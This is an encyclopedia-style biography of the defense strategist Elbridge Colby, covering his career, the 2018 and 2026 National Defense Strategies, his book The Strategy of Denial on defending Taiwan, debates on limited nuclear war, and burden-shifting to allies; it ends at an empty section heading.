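# Elbridge Colby, American defense strategist and Pentagon policy chief

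## Education and government posts up to the 2018 National Defense Strategy

Elbridge Colby (born 1979) is an American defense strategist who has served since April 2025 as Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's senior civilian adviser on strategy and relations with allies. He still held that office in September 2026, according to PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026). His best-known argument, set out at length in his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*, is that the United States has too few forces to fight everywhere and should prepare first to stop a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Before the book, he spent fifteen years in study and mostly junior posts, many of them concerned with intelligence or nuclear weapons, and then a year at the Pentagon, where he led the drafting of the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

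The National Defense Strategy is the Pentagon's main statement of which threats come first and how to shape forces to meet them. Directing work on it is now the Under Secretary's first duty in law. Under the U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, the Under Secretary also prepares the guidance that commanders use to write their war plans and the military services use to draw up their budgets. The office is also responsible for policy on overseas bases, nuclear planning, export controls and counterterrorism. The President appoints the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent, and nobody may take the job within seven years of leaving active duty as a regular officer.

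By law, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy ranks below two other under secretaries and the secretaries of the military departments. Dov Zakheim, a former under secretary of defense, overstated the rank when he called the job the third most senior in the Pentagon in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Bridge Colby Will Be Powerful as Under Secretary of Defense* (2025). The Under Secretary commands no troops and exerts influence through documents that guide other people's plans and spending. Since September 2025 the administration has also used the title "Under Secretary of War for Policy", which heads Colby's official biography, the Department of War's *Elbridge A. Colby*.

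Readers need to know three terms to follow much of Colby's early work. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act because the action would fail or do the opponent more harm than good. Nonproliferation means keeping more states, or terrorist groups, from getting nuclear weapons. Arms control means that states that already have weapons agree to limit their number, type or use, usually with some way to verify compliance. These aims can support one another, since an ally that trusts American nuclear protection has less reason to build its own bomb. They can also conflict, for instance when cuts agreed with a rival make that ally nervous.

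### Schools and first posts

Colby listed his schools and jobs in *To Consider the Nomination of Mr. Elbridge A. Colby* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record of his 2025 confirmation hearing. He attended Groton School, a Massachusetts boarding school, from 1994 to 1998 and earned a history degree from Harvard in 2002. He attended Yale Law School from 2006 to 2009 but never practiced law.

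He joined the State Department in June 2002, working first on budgets and later in the office for Israeli and Palestinian affairs. In 2003 the department lent him to the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed Iraq after the invasion, where he worked on the team for Baghdad's local government. He had opposed the war. Jacob Heilbrunn's *Elbridge Colby Wants to Finish What Donald Trump Started* (2023), a profile in Politico, quotes the columnist Ross Douthat, who shared an apartment with him at the time. Douthat recalled that Colby argued nightly with friends who all favored the invasion, and predicted "quagmire, destabilization and defeat". This is a friend's recollection from almost twenty years later, but it fits what Colby wrote afterward.

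From about September 2003 to June 2004, Colby was a trainee at the Central Intelligence Agency. He then spent a year on the staff of a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush had created the commission after inspectors failed to find the weapons he had cited as his main public reason for invading Iraq. In March 2005 the commissioners reported that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about those weapons. The hearing record does not credit Colby with any particular finding.

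In response to the same failures, Congress had created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence at the end of 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies. Colby was special assistant to its chief of staff from June 2005 to June 2006. His first articles, in 2007, were about intelligence reform. By that summer he was publishing on deterrence, which he worked on for the next decade.

### Nuclear weapons and the meaning of stability

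While at Yale, Colby became an expert adviser to the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, which sat in 2008 and 2009. Congress had asked the bipartisan panel what nuclear forces the country needed. The panel, led by former defense secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger, concluded that the United States should keep a nuclear deterrent for as long as others had nuclear weapons, while seeking further reductions with Russia. Colby had no vote on the recommendations, but he drafted background papers on the American nuclear force, alliances, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and a nuclear-armed Iran. The United States Institute of Peace published the papers in a companion volume.

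In September 2009, just out of law school, Colby went to the Pentagon on loan from Yale and worked in Washington and Geneva as a policy adviser to the team negotiating New START, one of President Obama's chief arms control agreements. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which can reach the other's homeland, and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers to carry them. Inspections and regular data exchanges let each side check the other's compliance. Colby, who later served in both Trump administrations, received the Department of Defense's Medal for Exceptional Public Service for his part in the negotiations. The public record doesn't show which provisions he worked on, but as a thirty-year-old adviser on a large delegation, he probably had little say over the main limits.

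From September 2010 to December 2013 he worked at CNA, a research center that serves the Navy and Marine Corps. Zakheim, an occasional mentor there, writes that he could tell Colby would not stay, because analysts at such centers need time-consuming approvals before they publish anything. Colby still published a good deal. In 2013 he and Michael Gerson edited *Strategic Stability: Contending Interpretations*, which contains his fullest attempt in these years to define a basic term, strategic stability.

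The Obama administration had put strategic stability at the center of its nuclear relations with Russia and China, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted when it hosted a discussion of the book, but specialists disagreed about what the term meant. The older meaning dates from the 1950s. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of its originators, wrote the book's foreword, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes him as saying there that he was "brought up on" the stability of mutual deterrence and found it easy enough to understand. If a country kept all its nuclear bombers on a few open airfields, a surprise attack could destroy them within the hour, so in a crisis its leaders would feel pressure to use the bombers before losing them. The enemy, aware of this, would feel pressure to strike even sooner. If the same weapons were on submarines that nobody could find, neither side would feel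 that pressure.

In his own chapter, subtitled "Reconciling Stability and Deterrence", Colby kept the older concern that a state might start a war because it feared being disarmed. But he wanted a definition of stability that left room for deliberate threats to use nuclear weapons in defense of vital interests. On this view, no state in a stable situation would enter a nuclear war through panic or miscalculation, though a state might still choose to fight over something it valued enough. He made this distinction because American alliances rest partly on a promise to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally if necessary. Calling every such threat destabilizing would imply that the alliances are destabilizing too.

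The definition is hard to apply when rivals disagree about whose vital interests are at stake, as China and the United States do over Taiwan. One side may see a threat as the defense of a friend while the other sees it as coercion. Another chapter, posted by the Carnegie Endowment, argues more modestly that any definition should be judged by its clarity, since without an agreed one people arguing about missile defense or precision weapons talk past each other. Colby's definition does reasonably well on that test because it separates a fear that both sides would like to remove from a political dispute that no choice of weapons will settle.

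From January 2014 to May 2017 he worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He still wrote about nuclear questions there, but conventional forces took up more of his work. Two months after arriving, he published an article with the Republican congressman Randy Forbes on how the United States was losing its military edge over China. In 2015 and 2016 he also wrote repeatedly about how NATO should defend itself against Russia, so his near-exclusive focus on Asia came later.

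Heilbrunn, relying on a 2015 Wall Street Journal report, writes that Jeb Bush's presidential campaign was seriously considering Colby for a top job until "prominent, interventionist neoconservatives" objected. Neoconservatives here are Republicans who favor using American power, including force, to spread democracy and remove hostile regimes. Colby calls himself a realist, meaning that he starts from the balance of power and a narrower idea of the national interest. Zakheim, one of the campaign's two national security advisers, does not remember anyone excluding Colby, but allows that it could have happened at a lower level. His doubt deserves some weight because he was there, though he was writing a decade after the newspaper report. Colby did not get the job, and later joined Donald Trump's administration.

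### Writing the 2018 strategy

Colby became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Strategy and Force Development in May 2017. The post is mid-level, with an assistant secretary, an under secretary and the deputy secretary between it and the Secretary of Defense. While in the post, he worked on two documents that are easy to confuse.

The first was the National Security Strategy, the President's broad statement on foreign policy, economic policy and defense. The White House led the drafting, and Colby was the Pentagon's main representative. Trump announced the strategy on December 18, 2017. It classed China and Russia as "revisionist powers", states that want to change the international order in their favor. The second was the Pentagon's own National Defense Strategy, which Secretary of Defense James Mattis released on January 19, 2018. Brookings' *How to read the 2018 National Defense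 Strategy* explains that Congress had ordered it to replace an older review that was fully public. Lawmakers also required the Pentagon to rank the threats by priority, according to the Congressional Research Service. The full text is secret, but an eleven-page summary is public.

The most quoted line of the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) is that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern" in American national security. This was a large change of emphasis after sixteen years of war in Afghanistan and a long campaign in Iraq. Officials and commentators soon called the idea great-power competition, meaning long-term rivalry among major states. The summary accused China of using military modernization, influence operations and "predatory economics" to bend its neighbors to its will. It judged that Beijing wanted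 regional hegemony in the near term and later to displace the United States as the world's leading power. Regional hegemony here means enough dominance over the Indo-Pacific to set the terms on which other states trade and form alliances. Russia, according to the summary, wanted a veto over its neighbors' decisions and the break-up of NATO.

The public text of the 2018 strategy lists long-term competition with both China and Russia as the Pentagon's principal priorities. At the press briefing, which Jim Garamone covered for the department's news service in *DoD Official* (2018), Colby also spoke of the two countries together and named Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East as the key theaters. His official biography, however, describes the strategy as giving priority to China's military buildup, and Heilbrunn's profile describes it as focusing on China as the principal threat. This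 China-first reading probably owes something to what Colby argued afterward, though the secret text may rank the two countries more sharply.

The strategy's military reasoning starts with the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States spent months moving a huge force to the edge of the battlefield, undisturbed, and attacked when it was ready. Colby told reporters that China and Russia had "gone to school" on that war and had spent 25 years working out how to prevent a repeat. They built missiles, air defenses and other weapons that could hit American bases and ships on the way in and keep reinforcements at a distance. An attacker who can hold off American forces for a few weeks may be able to seize what it wants and leave the United States to decide whether to fight to take it back. Colby called the resulting erosion of the American military advantage the main challenge facing the Pentagon.

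So the drafters changed what they asked of the armed forces. They arranged forces in four layers:

- "contact" forces, which compete with rivals every day below the level of war;
- "blunt" forces, already near the likely battlefield, which delay an attack, weaken it or stop it outright;
- "surge" forces, which arrive later to win the war;
- "homeland" forces, which defend the United States itself.

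The blunt layer was new, since the Desert Storm approach had relied heavily on the surge. Much of Colby's later thinking about Taiwan developed from the blunt layer.

The 2018 National Defense Strategy also called for armed forces that, once fully mobilized, could defeat aggression by one major power while deterring opportunists elsewhere. Earlier planners had aimed to handle two regional wars at about the same time, against much weaker enemies such as Iraq and North Korea. Colby spent the years after the strategy's release arguing that a force sized to defeat one major power would have little left for other conflicts, so its leaders would have to decide where to send it first.

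The 2018 National Defense Strategy covers new technology fairly briefly. In it, the department promised to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, artificial intelligence and machine learning, and to adopt commercial breakthroughs quickly. It also warns that because so much of this technology comes from private companies, rivals will be able to get it too.

### Whose strategy it was

Colby told the Senate in 2025 that he had led "the development and rollout" of the strategy, and called his deputy, Jim Mitre, "instrumental in the success of that effort". Senators of both parties credited Colby with a leading role. The department gave him its Medal for Distinguished Public Service for the work.

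None of them had the authority to issue the strategy. Mattis, a retired Marine general who had fought in Iraq, approved the draft and presented it himself, and Zakheim rightly notes that it would never have appeared without Mattis's approval. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an interviewer that Mattis's "ownership" of the strategy gave him confidence that it would change the military's behavior. The White House had already set the premise about China and Russia in December, and the Obama administration had earlier announced its own turn toward Asia. It is fairest to say that Colby ran the drafting and made much of the argument, on a premise that his superiors already shared.

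By Heilbrunn's account, Colby met resistance to the strategy from U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and from the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Navy and the Air Force helped him prevail. Heilbrunn does not explain their motives, but Central Command probably objected because it stood to lose forces if the Middle East became a lower priority, and the Navy and Air Force probably backed Colby because a war in the western Pacific would depend mostly on ships and aircraft. This is one journalist's account, given five years later in a profile of Colby, so the details may well favor his side.

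Some critics outside the Pentagon doubted that "competition" could guide decisions. The political scientist Daniel Nexon argued in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that Washington was treating competition as an end rather than a means to particular goals, which left officials with no way to tell which contests mattered. Ali Wyne, in his 2022 book *America's Great-Power Opportunity*, worried that a country that defines its policy by its rivals will end up reacting to whatever they do. On the right, Dan Caldwell of the Center for Renewing America, a pro-Trump think tank, warned in 2023 that conservatives who treat war with China as inevitable might help to start one. Colby had tried to head off that charge at the 2018 briefing by saying that the National Defense Strategy was "not a strategy of confrontation".

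The summary itself partly supports the first complaint. Its eleven objectives include keeping a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and the Western Hemisphere, preventing terrorist attacks, and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An officer deciding whether to send an air defense battery to Japan or to the Persian Gulf could cite the document to justify either. The one-war standard is a better guide because it forces a choice, but the public text does not settle whether China or Russia should come first.

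Colby left the Pentagon in July 2018. The next month, Congress amended the law to make the Under Secretary responsible for developing the National Defense Strategy and carrying it out. Until then, the law had mentioned little strategy work for the office beyond helping with contingency plans. By March 2019, Colby and the former Obama official James Miller were asking in print whether the Pentagon was truly committed to the strategy Colby had helped write.

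## The Marathon Initiative and The Strategy of Denial

Colby returned to CNAS, his old think tank, in August 2018 to direct its defense program, and stayed less than a year. CNAS (2018) had announced the appointment in June, while he was still at the Pentagon, and gave the program the job of shaping debate as the department turned toward great-power competition. In November he published two long essays on how a war with China or Russia might go and what part nuclear weapons would play in it. The essays contain much of the reasoning in his later book about Taiwan. In January 2019 he testified on great-power competition before the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose *China and Russia* (2019) records the hearing.

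In 2019 Colby and A. Wess Mitchell founded the Marathon Initiative, a research organization that works on diplomatic, military and economic strategies for a long competition with great powers. According to Colby's questionnaire for the Senate Armed Services Committee, the initiative began as a program inside the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) and became fully independent in 2020. Mitchell had co-founded CEPA in 2005 with Larry Hirsch, who later became Marathon's chairman.

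The Marathon Initiative says, without naming donors, that its money comes from private individuals, foundations, and U.S. government grants and contracts, and that it accepts none from corporations or foreign sources. One known government customer is the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military trends. It commissioned *Getting Strategic Deprioritization Right* (2023), a study led by Mitchell and Jakub Grygiel with contributions from Colby.

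Mitchell had been Assistant Secretary of State for European and Eurasian Affairs in the first Trump administration, responsible for relations with 50 countries, and had written a history of Habsburg grand strategy. For Marathon he wrote *Strategic Sequencing*, on how Byzantium, Venice, Habsburg Austria and the British Empire dealt with several threats at once. Early in 2020, Colby and Mitchell argued in *The Age of Great-Power Competition* that behind the daily commotion of Trump's foreign policy, the United States was preparing for rivalry with China and Russia. The founders did not always agree on what to do first. Mitchell later proposed helping to defeat Russia in Ukraine before China was ready to move on Taiwan, while Colby wanted to put Asia first from the start.

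Colby co-wrote all his Marathon studies, which covered ending a war before it escalates too far, sharing defense burdens with allies, and China's ability to strike the American homeland. He also consulted part-time. The questionnaire lists the advisory firms WestExec Advisors (2018 to 2021), American Global Strategies, Telemus Group and TechSource, but not their clients. It also lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Marathon's rule against corporate money applied to the organization and did not prevent Colby, its co-founder, from working for private consultancies.

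Yale University Press published *The Strategy of Denial* in 2021. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense published a Chinese translation in 2022, and Polish, Korean and Japanese editions followed in 2023. In an April 2022 podcast for the Hoover Institution, Colby called the book his "own platonic ideal" of the thinking behind the 2018 National Defense Strategy, without the bureaucratic compromises. According to a review posted by CNAS (2021), the 2018 document had identified the threats without offering a robust new strategy to meet them, and Colby had now taken up that task.

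### From Asia to Taiwan

Colby says that he has no special affection for Taiwan and came to focus on it by deduction. He starts with Asia. A review reposted in The Marathon Initiative's *Elbridge Colby Featured in RealClear Politics* (2021) summarizes his case that the region has more than half of the world's people and the fastest-growing economies. A state that dominated the world's largest market could decide who traded there and on what terms. Colby expects that China would use this power to weaken American industry, gain influence over American companies and institutions, and eventually coerce Americans at home. In the podcast he treats the danger as too obvious to need much argument. But a dominant China would presumably still want to sell to Americans, so how much Americans would lose depends on how harsh its terms were.

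Colby thinks only China is strong enough to dominate Asia. Japan is much smaller, and India still has a long way to develop. In Foreign Policy (2019), he allowed that Russia might break up NATO and dominate eastern Europe, but that would be a smaller gain. He thinks regional hegemony would be enough for China, with governments from Manila to Tokyo adjusting their trade and alliances to suit Beijing, and he does not expect it to govern its neighbors directly.

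Colby thinks the United States is neither able nor willing to act alone to keep China from dominating Asia, and that Asian states could not prevent it without the United States. He therefore wants states to act together in what he calls an anti-hegemonic coalition. He describes it as "more of an idea than a thing", and it needs no single treaty. The Independent Institute lists his proposed members as Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, with the United States as the "cornerstone balancer".

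Colby draws a defense perimeter around the places that the United States should commit itself to defend, and members of the coalition are not automatically included. He judges each candidate by how defensible it is and how much it adds to the coalition. Kelley Jhong, a U.S. Army officer, sets out the results in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Strategy of Denial*. Japan, Australia and the Pacific islands are the foundation of the perimeter. Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea are also inside it, although they are dangerously close to China. Mongolia and Kyrgyzstan are too weak and exposed to include, while New Zealand, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh would add little. India does not need an American alliance because it will resist Chinese domination anyway. Jhong found it refreshing that Colby named the states to leave out.

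Colby then argues that China could break such a coalition without fighting all of it by using a "focused and sequential strategy", which means "sequentially isolating and subjugating enough vulnerable members" to make the rest give up. He assumes that Asian governments would prefer not to be dominated by China, but also want to make money and stay out of a war. They will risk joining only if they trust the United States to defend them. China's best target is therefore a place that is easy to reach and closely associated with American promises of protection.

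Taiwan fits that description. China has a relatively strong claim to the island, which matters to the defense of Japan and produces advanced computer chips. In the book, Colby expects China to turn next to the Philippines and then Vietnam. CIMSEC's *The Strategy of Denial*, a review from a maritime security group, reports the same sequence. In the podcast, Colby instead named the Philippines and perhaps South Korea. He said China would not need to sail into Tokyo Bay, because at some point the Japanese government would decide that resistance was no longer worth it.

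Colby describes the strategy he thinks would serve China best, which may differ from the one Chinese leaders have chosen. He defends this method by arguing that a country prepared for a good strategy will find a bad one easier to beat. *China's Strategy Needs Study, Not Assumptions* (2022) disputes this. Preparations against the best strategy may be useless against the second best, since layers of defenses around Taiwan would do nothing if China first used trade and political pressure to draw other members out of the coalition. The criticism, which Jhong also makes in similar form, is fair where China relies on money and politics. It is weaker where the alternative is purely military, because many of the aircraft, submarines and missiles that could sink an invasion fleet off Taiwan could also sink one off the Philippines.

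### Denial and its alternatives

A denial defense is a plan to make the attack itself fail. To conquer Taiwan, China must land an army, keep it supplied and hold the island against whoever tries to take it back. The defenders need to prevent only one of those things. The Washington Examiner's *How to stop worrying and prevent Chinese hegemony* gives the example of Britain in 1940, which only had to stop the German army from crossing the Channel and could do so without defeating Germany.

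By contrast, a country that relies on punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterward, for example by bombing its cities or cutting off its trade, until the attacker gives up what it has taken. Colby objects that both sides can inflict pain, so the one that cares more is likely to win. A country that can stop an invasion force from landing has less need to win such a contest. In *Against the Great Powers* (2018), one of the two essays from his CNAS year, he conceded that the United States might well lose a "pure contest of resolve" with China over Taiwan.

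Denial is also a lower standard than military dominance, which is the ability to beat an opponent in any kind of fight. The United States was nearly dominant after the Cold War, but in *How the United States Could Lose a Great Power War* (2019), Colby and the defense analyst David Ochmanek wrote that the balance around Taiwan had become "something much more competitive". Colby does not think higher defense budgets would restore dominance, and says the country will be lucky to keep pace.

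Colby also does not want to change the government in Beijing. He told the podcast's host that even a democratic China would probably be a problem because it would be so strong, and pointed to Russia, where Boris Yeltsin's reforms gave way to Vladimir Putin. He eventually wants détente, an easing of tension between countries that remain rivals, but only after the United States has rebuilt its position. This would leave the Communist Party in power, so Americans have some reason to worry that it sounds like accommodation. Leaving the party in power also helps Colby's case for keeping a war limited, because a Chinese leader who believes that Washington wants to overthrow the government has less to lose by fighting on.

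Colby puts the American interest in Taiwan, and in Asia generally, at about 70 percent, where 100 would mean national survival. The number is only a figure of speech, but it explains his concern that Americans will refuse to fight for Taiwan, or will give up partway as they did in Vietnam, if defending it demands more sacrifice than the interest justifies.

### An invasion of Taiwan, step by step

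The invasion that worries Colby most is a fait accompli, the kind of quick seizure he had in mind in the 2018 strategy. If Chinese troops took Taipei within days and with little bloodshed, the United States could still gather a fleet, bomb ports and missile sites in China, and fight its way to the island. But by then Washington would look like the side that was escalating, and its allies might refuse to help.

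Under a denial defense, Taiwan's forces and the nearby "blunt" forces of the 2018 National Defense Strategy would attack the invasion fleet immediately, and the "surge" reinforcements would follow. Some planners would put more money into the blunt forces and others into the surge forces. Colby wants more money for both, because he thinks losing this war would harm the United States more than losing any other.

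Even if a defense failed to stop the landing, it would force China to attack harder and more widely to succeed. If American aircraft were flying from bases in Japan, for instance, China might have to bomb Japan to stop them, which would make Japan an enemy too. Colby thinks the brutality of such an assault would make Americans and their allies readier to fight. His historical examples are Fort Sumter, where the South fired first in the American Civil War, and Pearl Harbor.

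If the landing failed, Chinese leaders would have to accept the failure or start a bigger war against a coalition they had just alarmed. Colby calls this putting the burden of escalation on China. The United States would not march on Beijing, and could accept an end to the war that left Taiwan free. Colby hopes Chinese leaders would foresee this and never attack.

In 2022 he doubted that American forces were ready to do it. In the podcast he referred to the "Davidson window", named after an American admiral who had warned that China wanted to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. Colby complained that the Pentagon was putting too much effort into weapons for the 2030s, which might encourage China to move before they arrived.

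The book's last chapters cover how such a war might end and what to do if China takes the island anyway. A 2022 review from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, called them the most useful part for strategists and policymakers. If denial fails, Colby recommends a "binding strategy", in which the coalition fights in a way that forces China to behave more aggressively if it wants to keep its gains. The aim is to make coalition members angry or frightened enough to bear the burden of retaking the lost territory.

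Jhong reasonably considers this part thin. As Colby says early in the book, making an opponent give something back is harder than stopping it from taking it. China could also undermine the strategy by holding Taiwan quietly and threatening nobody else for a while. To retake the island, the coalition would have to land an army on a defended coast within range of the Chinese mainland, and China would then have the defender's advantages that Colby counts on.

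### Would losing Taiwan give China Asia?

One can accept most of this argument and still doubt that so much depends on Taiwan, an island of 23 million people. Its fall would not immediately make Japan, India and Australia any poorer or less populous. Jhong suggests that China might afterward be content to exercise its power without force.

Colby agrees that taking Taiwan would not by itself make China dominant in Asia. "Taiwan is not the end of the story", in his view, because other governments would judge from what happened there whether American protection was worth having. If the United States failed, he thinks, each of them would have more reason to make its own arrangement with Beijing, and China could press the next one from a stronger position. He fears a series of defections, some without any fighting.

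Colby's own examples partly weaken his argument that losing Taiwan would mean losing the region. In the same podcast, he noted that the invasion of Ukraine had united Russia's opponents and that Finland and Sweden looked likely to apply to join NATO. The conquest of Taiwan could similarly frighten Japan into arming much faster. His binding strategy even depends on that reaction, since it assumes that Chinese aggression will strengthen the coalition's resolve. He could answer that Russia had failed to win quickly and that other countries would draw a different lesson from a successful conquest. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how the war went. Neighbors might draw different conclusions if the United States fought hard and lost than if it stayed out. Colby's case for defending Taiwan remains reasonable, but its weakest step is the one from losing the island to losing the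 region, which relies on a forecast of how other governments would react.

### Could the war stay limited?

In a limited war, both sides hold back some of their weapons or leave some targets alone because they fear what would follow. Critics doubt that two nuclear powers could keep a war over Taiwan limited. Colby addressed the most serious version of this objection, that nobody can control a nuclear war once it starts, in his 2018 Foreign Affairs essay *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War*. He was answering William Perry, among others, who had helped lead the nuclear commission that Colby advised in 2008. Perry and others had written that a limited nuclear war was unlikely to be possible and that "preparing for one is folly".

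Colby replied that America's rivals seemed to disagree. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China were building accurate, lower-yield nuclear weapons that would add little in an all-out nuclear war but could be useful in a limited one. China might fire a few at American air and naval bases in the western Pacific to see whether the United States would keep fighting. If American leaders had convinced themselves that any nuclear use must end in catastrophe, they could only back down or threaten national suicide, and China might guess that they would back down.

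He was equally dismissive of hawks who wanted to be able to destroy all of China's or Russia's nuclear weapons in a first strike. American forces would have to find and hit mobile launchers, submarines and aircraft within hours, and even a handful of surviving weapons could kill enormous numbers of Americans. He proposed a modest number of lower-yield weapons for use against invasion fleets and troops. In a BNN Bloomberg interview, *The Future of Nuclear Weapons and the Next Great War*, he favored a low-yield missile on submarines because improving Russian and Chinese air defenses had made other means of delivery less certain. He also opposed any American promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

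Reviewers have sometimes overstated Colby's confidence that a war with China could be contained. According to Clyde Prestowitz's *Elbridge Colby Featured in The Washington Post (Book Review)* (2021), Colby believes the United States and its allies can win and also keep the fighting from spreading beyond the South China Sea. Asked about controlling a war this way in the Hoover Institution podcast, Colby said, "I don't think we could control it", and added that he assumed significant escalation. He claims that each side would have reasons to stop short of the worst escalation, and that good planning can strengthen China's reasons to do so.

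That more careful claim is plausible. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, without using nuclear weapons. But those were small wars over remote ground, and Colby acknowledges that two superpowers have never fought a limited war. Russia and China have built weapons that show their planners think limited nuclear use might work, but leaders who are frightened, poorly informed and losing ships might not know when to stop.

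The speed and targets of the strikes Colby proposes make a war harder to stop. He wants American forces to quickly strike the conventional and tactical nuclear forces that China would use to take and hold territory, while sparing the weapons it needs for basic retaliation. But some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If these were hit, Chinese officers might not be able to tell that the strikes were limited. They might fear that they were about to lose their nuclear force, which is the fear Colby's own definition of strategic stability was meant to remove.

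The other problem comes from his wish to keep nuclear weapons in reserve in case conventional defenses weaken. He wrote in 2018 that if the American advantage in East Asia kept shrinking, the United States might have to use nuclear forces to halt a conventional Chinese attack. The United States would then be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it would bear the burden of escalation that his strategy is meant to place on China.

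## Record as Under Secretary since April 2025

Colby took office on April 9, 2025, and still held it in early December 2026. He had long argued that the United States should put Asia first. To defend Europe, the Middle East and South Korea, he favors burden-shifting, which means making allies chiefly responsible for the conventional (non-nuclear) defense of their own regions. Under the older American approach, burden-sharing, allies were asked to spend more while the United States kept the leading role. Under burden-shifting, European armies would have to stop a Russian attack mostly by themselves, with American help for what they could not yet do.

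Colby's record in office is harder to assess than his book, because an Under Secretary advises and drafts while the President and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decide, and because much of what the press attributes to Colby comes from unnamed officials. A 2025 article carried by Yahoo described him as making rogue decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the "entire purpose" of Colby's job was to give Hegseth policy recommendations.

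### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

Colby's office was in charge of drafting the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which Hegseth signed on January 23, 2026. The strategy is the best evidence of what the office wanted. It lists four tasks in order: defend the homeland, deter China, get allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuild the industry that makes American weapons, partly by adopting technologies such as artificial intelligence.

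Homeland defense here includes sealing the border, acting against drug traffickers, building the missile shield that Trump calls Golden Dome, and guaranteeing access to Greenland and the Panama Canal. Little of this comes from *The Strategy of Denial*. The department cites Trump as its authority for putting the homeland first, so the ranking was probably his. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon policy shop stonewalling Congress, Republican senators say*, the China hawks whom Colby had once championed were already grumbling about the expected emphasis on the homeland months before the release.

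The pages on China are much closer to Colby's writing. The department argues that a state dominating the Indo-Pacific could "effectively veto Americans' access to the world's economic center of gravity". It promises to prevent this with a "strong denial defense along the First Island Chain". Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) explains that this line of islands includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. The stated goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them", and the department says this does not require a change of government in Beijing. It wants a "decent peace" that China could also accept, similar to the détente Colby described in 2022.

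The word "Taiwan" does not appear in the public text of the strategy, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted on its release. Senator Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, questioned Colby about the omission at a hearing on March 3, 2026. Breaking Defense's *‘Strong and clear, but quiet’* reports that Wicker listed it among the strategy's "flaws" and said that the document "obfuscates the threat posed by the Chinese Communist Party". Colby answered that the administration meant to be "strong and clear, but quiet", and that nobody could doubt its focus on being able to deny aggression along the island chain. Wicker conceded that the phrase "seems to be a way of talking about Taiwan without mentioning it".

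The omission probably matters little to military planners, since a force that can defend the whole chain must be able to defend Taiwan. It matters more to the Asian governments that, as Colby has argued, will judge American protection by how the United States treats Taiwan. Not naming the island makes it easier to negotiate with Beijing, but it reduces the reassurance his coalition depends on.

Wicker's "most troubling" complaint was that the strategy did not mention the nuclear threat. That overstates the case. The strategy calls North Korea's nuclear forces a "clear and present danger", mentions that Russia is modernizing its arsenal, and gives a short paragraph to updating American forces. But that is very little from a man who spent his first decade in the field on nuclear deterrence. Colby also told Senator Deb Fischer that the Pentagon would not write a Nuclear Posture Review, the separate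 document in which past administrations set out their nuclear policy. He assured her that nuclear forces were "at the top of our priority list".

### The arithmetic behind burden-shifting

The department bases its case for burden-shifting on what it calls the simultaneity problem, the chance that two or more opponents will attack in different regions at about the same time. Under the one-war standard of 2018, American forces could not meet all of them, so the department proposes that allies handle the other wars. It compares the non-U.S. NATO members' combined economy of $26 trillion in 2024 with Russia's $2 trillion, and concludes that Europe can take "primary responsibility" for its own conventional defense "with critical but more limited U.S. support". It assigns the same responsibility to South Korea against North Korea, and to Israel and the Gulf states against Iran.

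At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members promised to raise military spending to 3.5 percent of gross domestic product and spend another 1.5 percent on related security needs. The department wants allies everywhere to meet that standard. It offers "model allies" priority in arms sales, joint production and intelligence-sharing. It cites Israel as an example, saying the country has shown that it can defend itself with limited American help.

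Colby is asking Japan and Australia to add to American forces in Asia, where the United States keeps the leading role, whereas he is asking Europeans to replace some American forces. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists burden-shifting and hemispheric security among the additions that set the strategy apart from earlier ones. It also says military leaders reportedly objected to some of the changes during drafting.

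The comparison of economies shows what Europe could afford, but not what forces it could field. A rich country with few air defense missiles may need years to buy more, and Russia could attack before they arrive. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also cites an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who warned against relying on allies without specifying what happens if they invest too little. The department offers rewards for spending, but it gives no date by which Europe must be ready and no list of tasks that American forces will stop doing.

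The Stimson Center analysis also finds a contradiction between asking allies to take over and promising that American forces will be able to "launch decisive operations against targets anywhere". An ally that expects Washington to step in has less reason to pay for its own defense. The analyst argues that "real burden-shifting requires limits on American commitments". This seems right about incentives, though a limit that allies believed might also tempt Russia or North Korea to test it.

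### Pressing the allies

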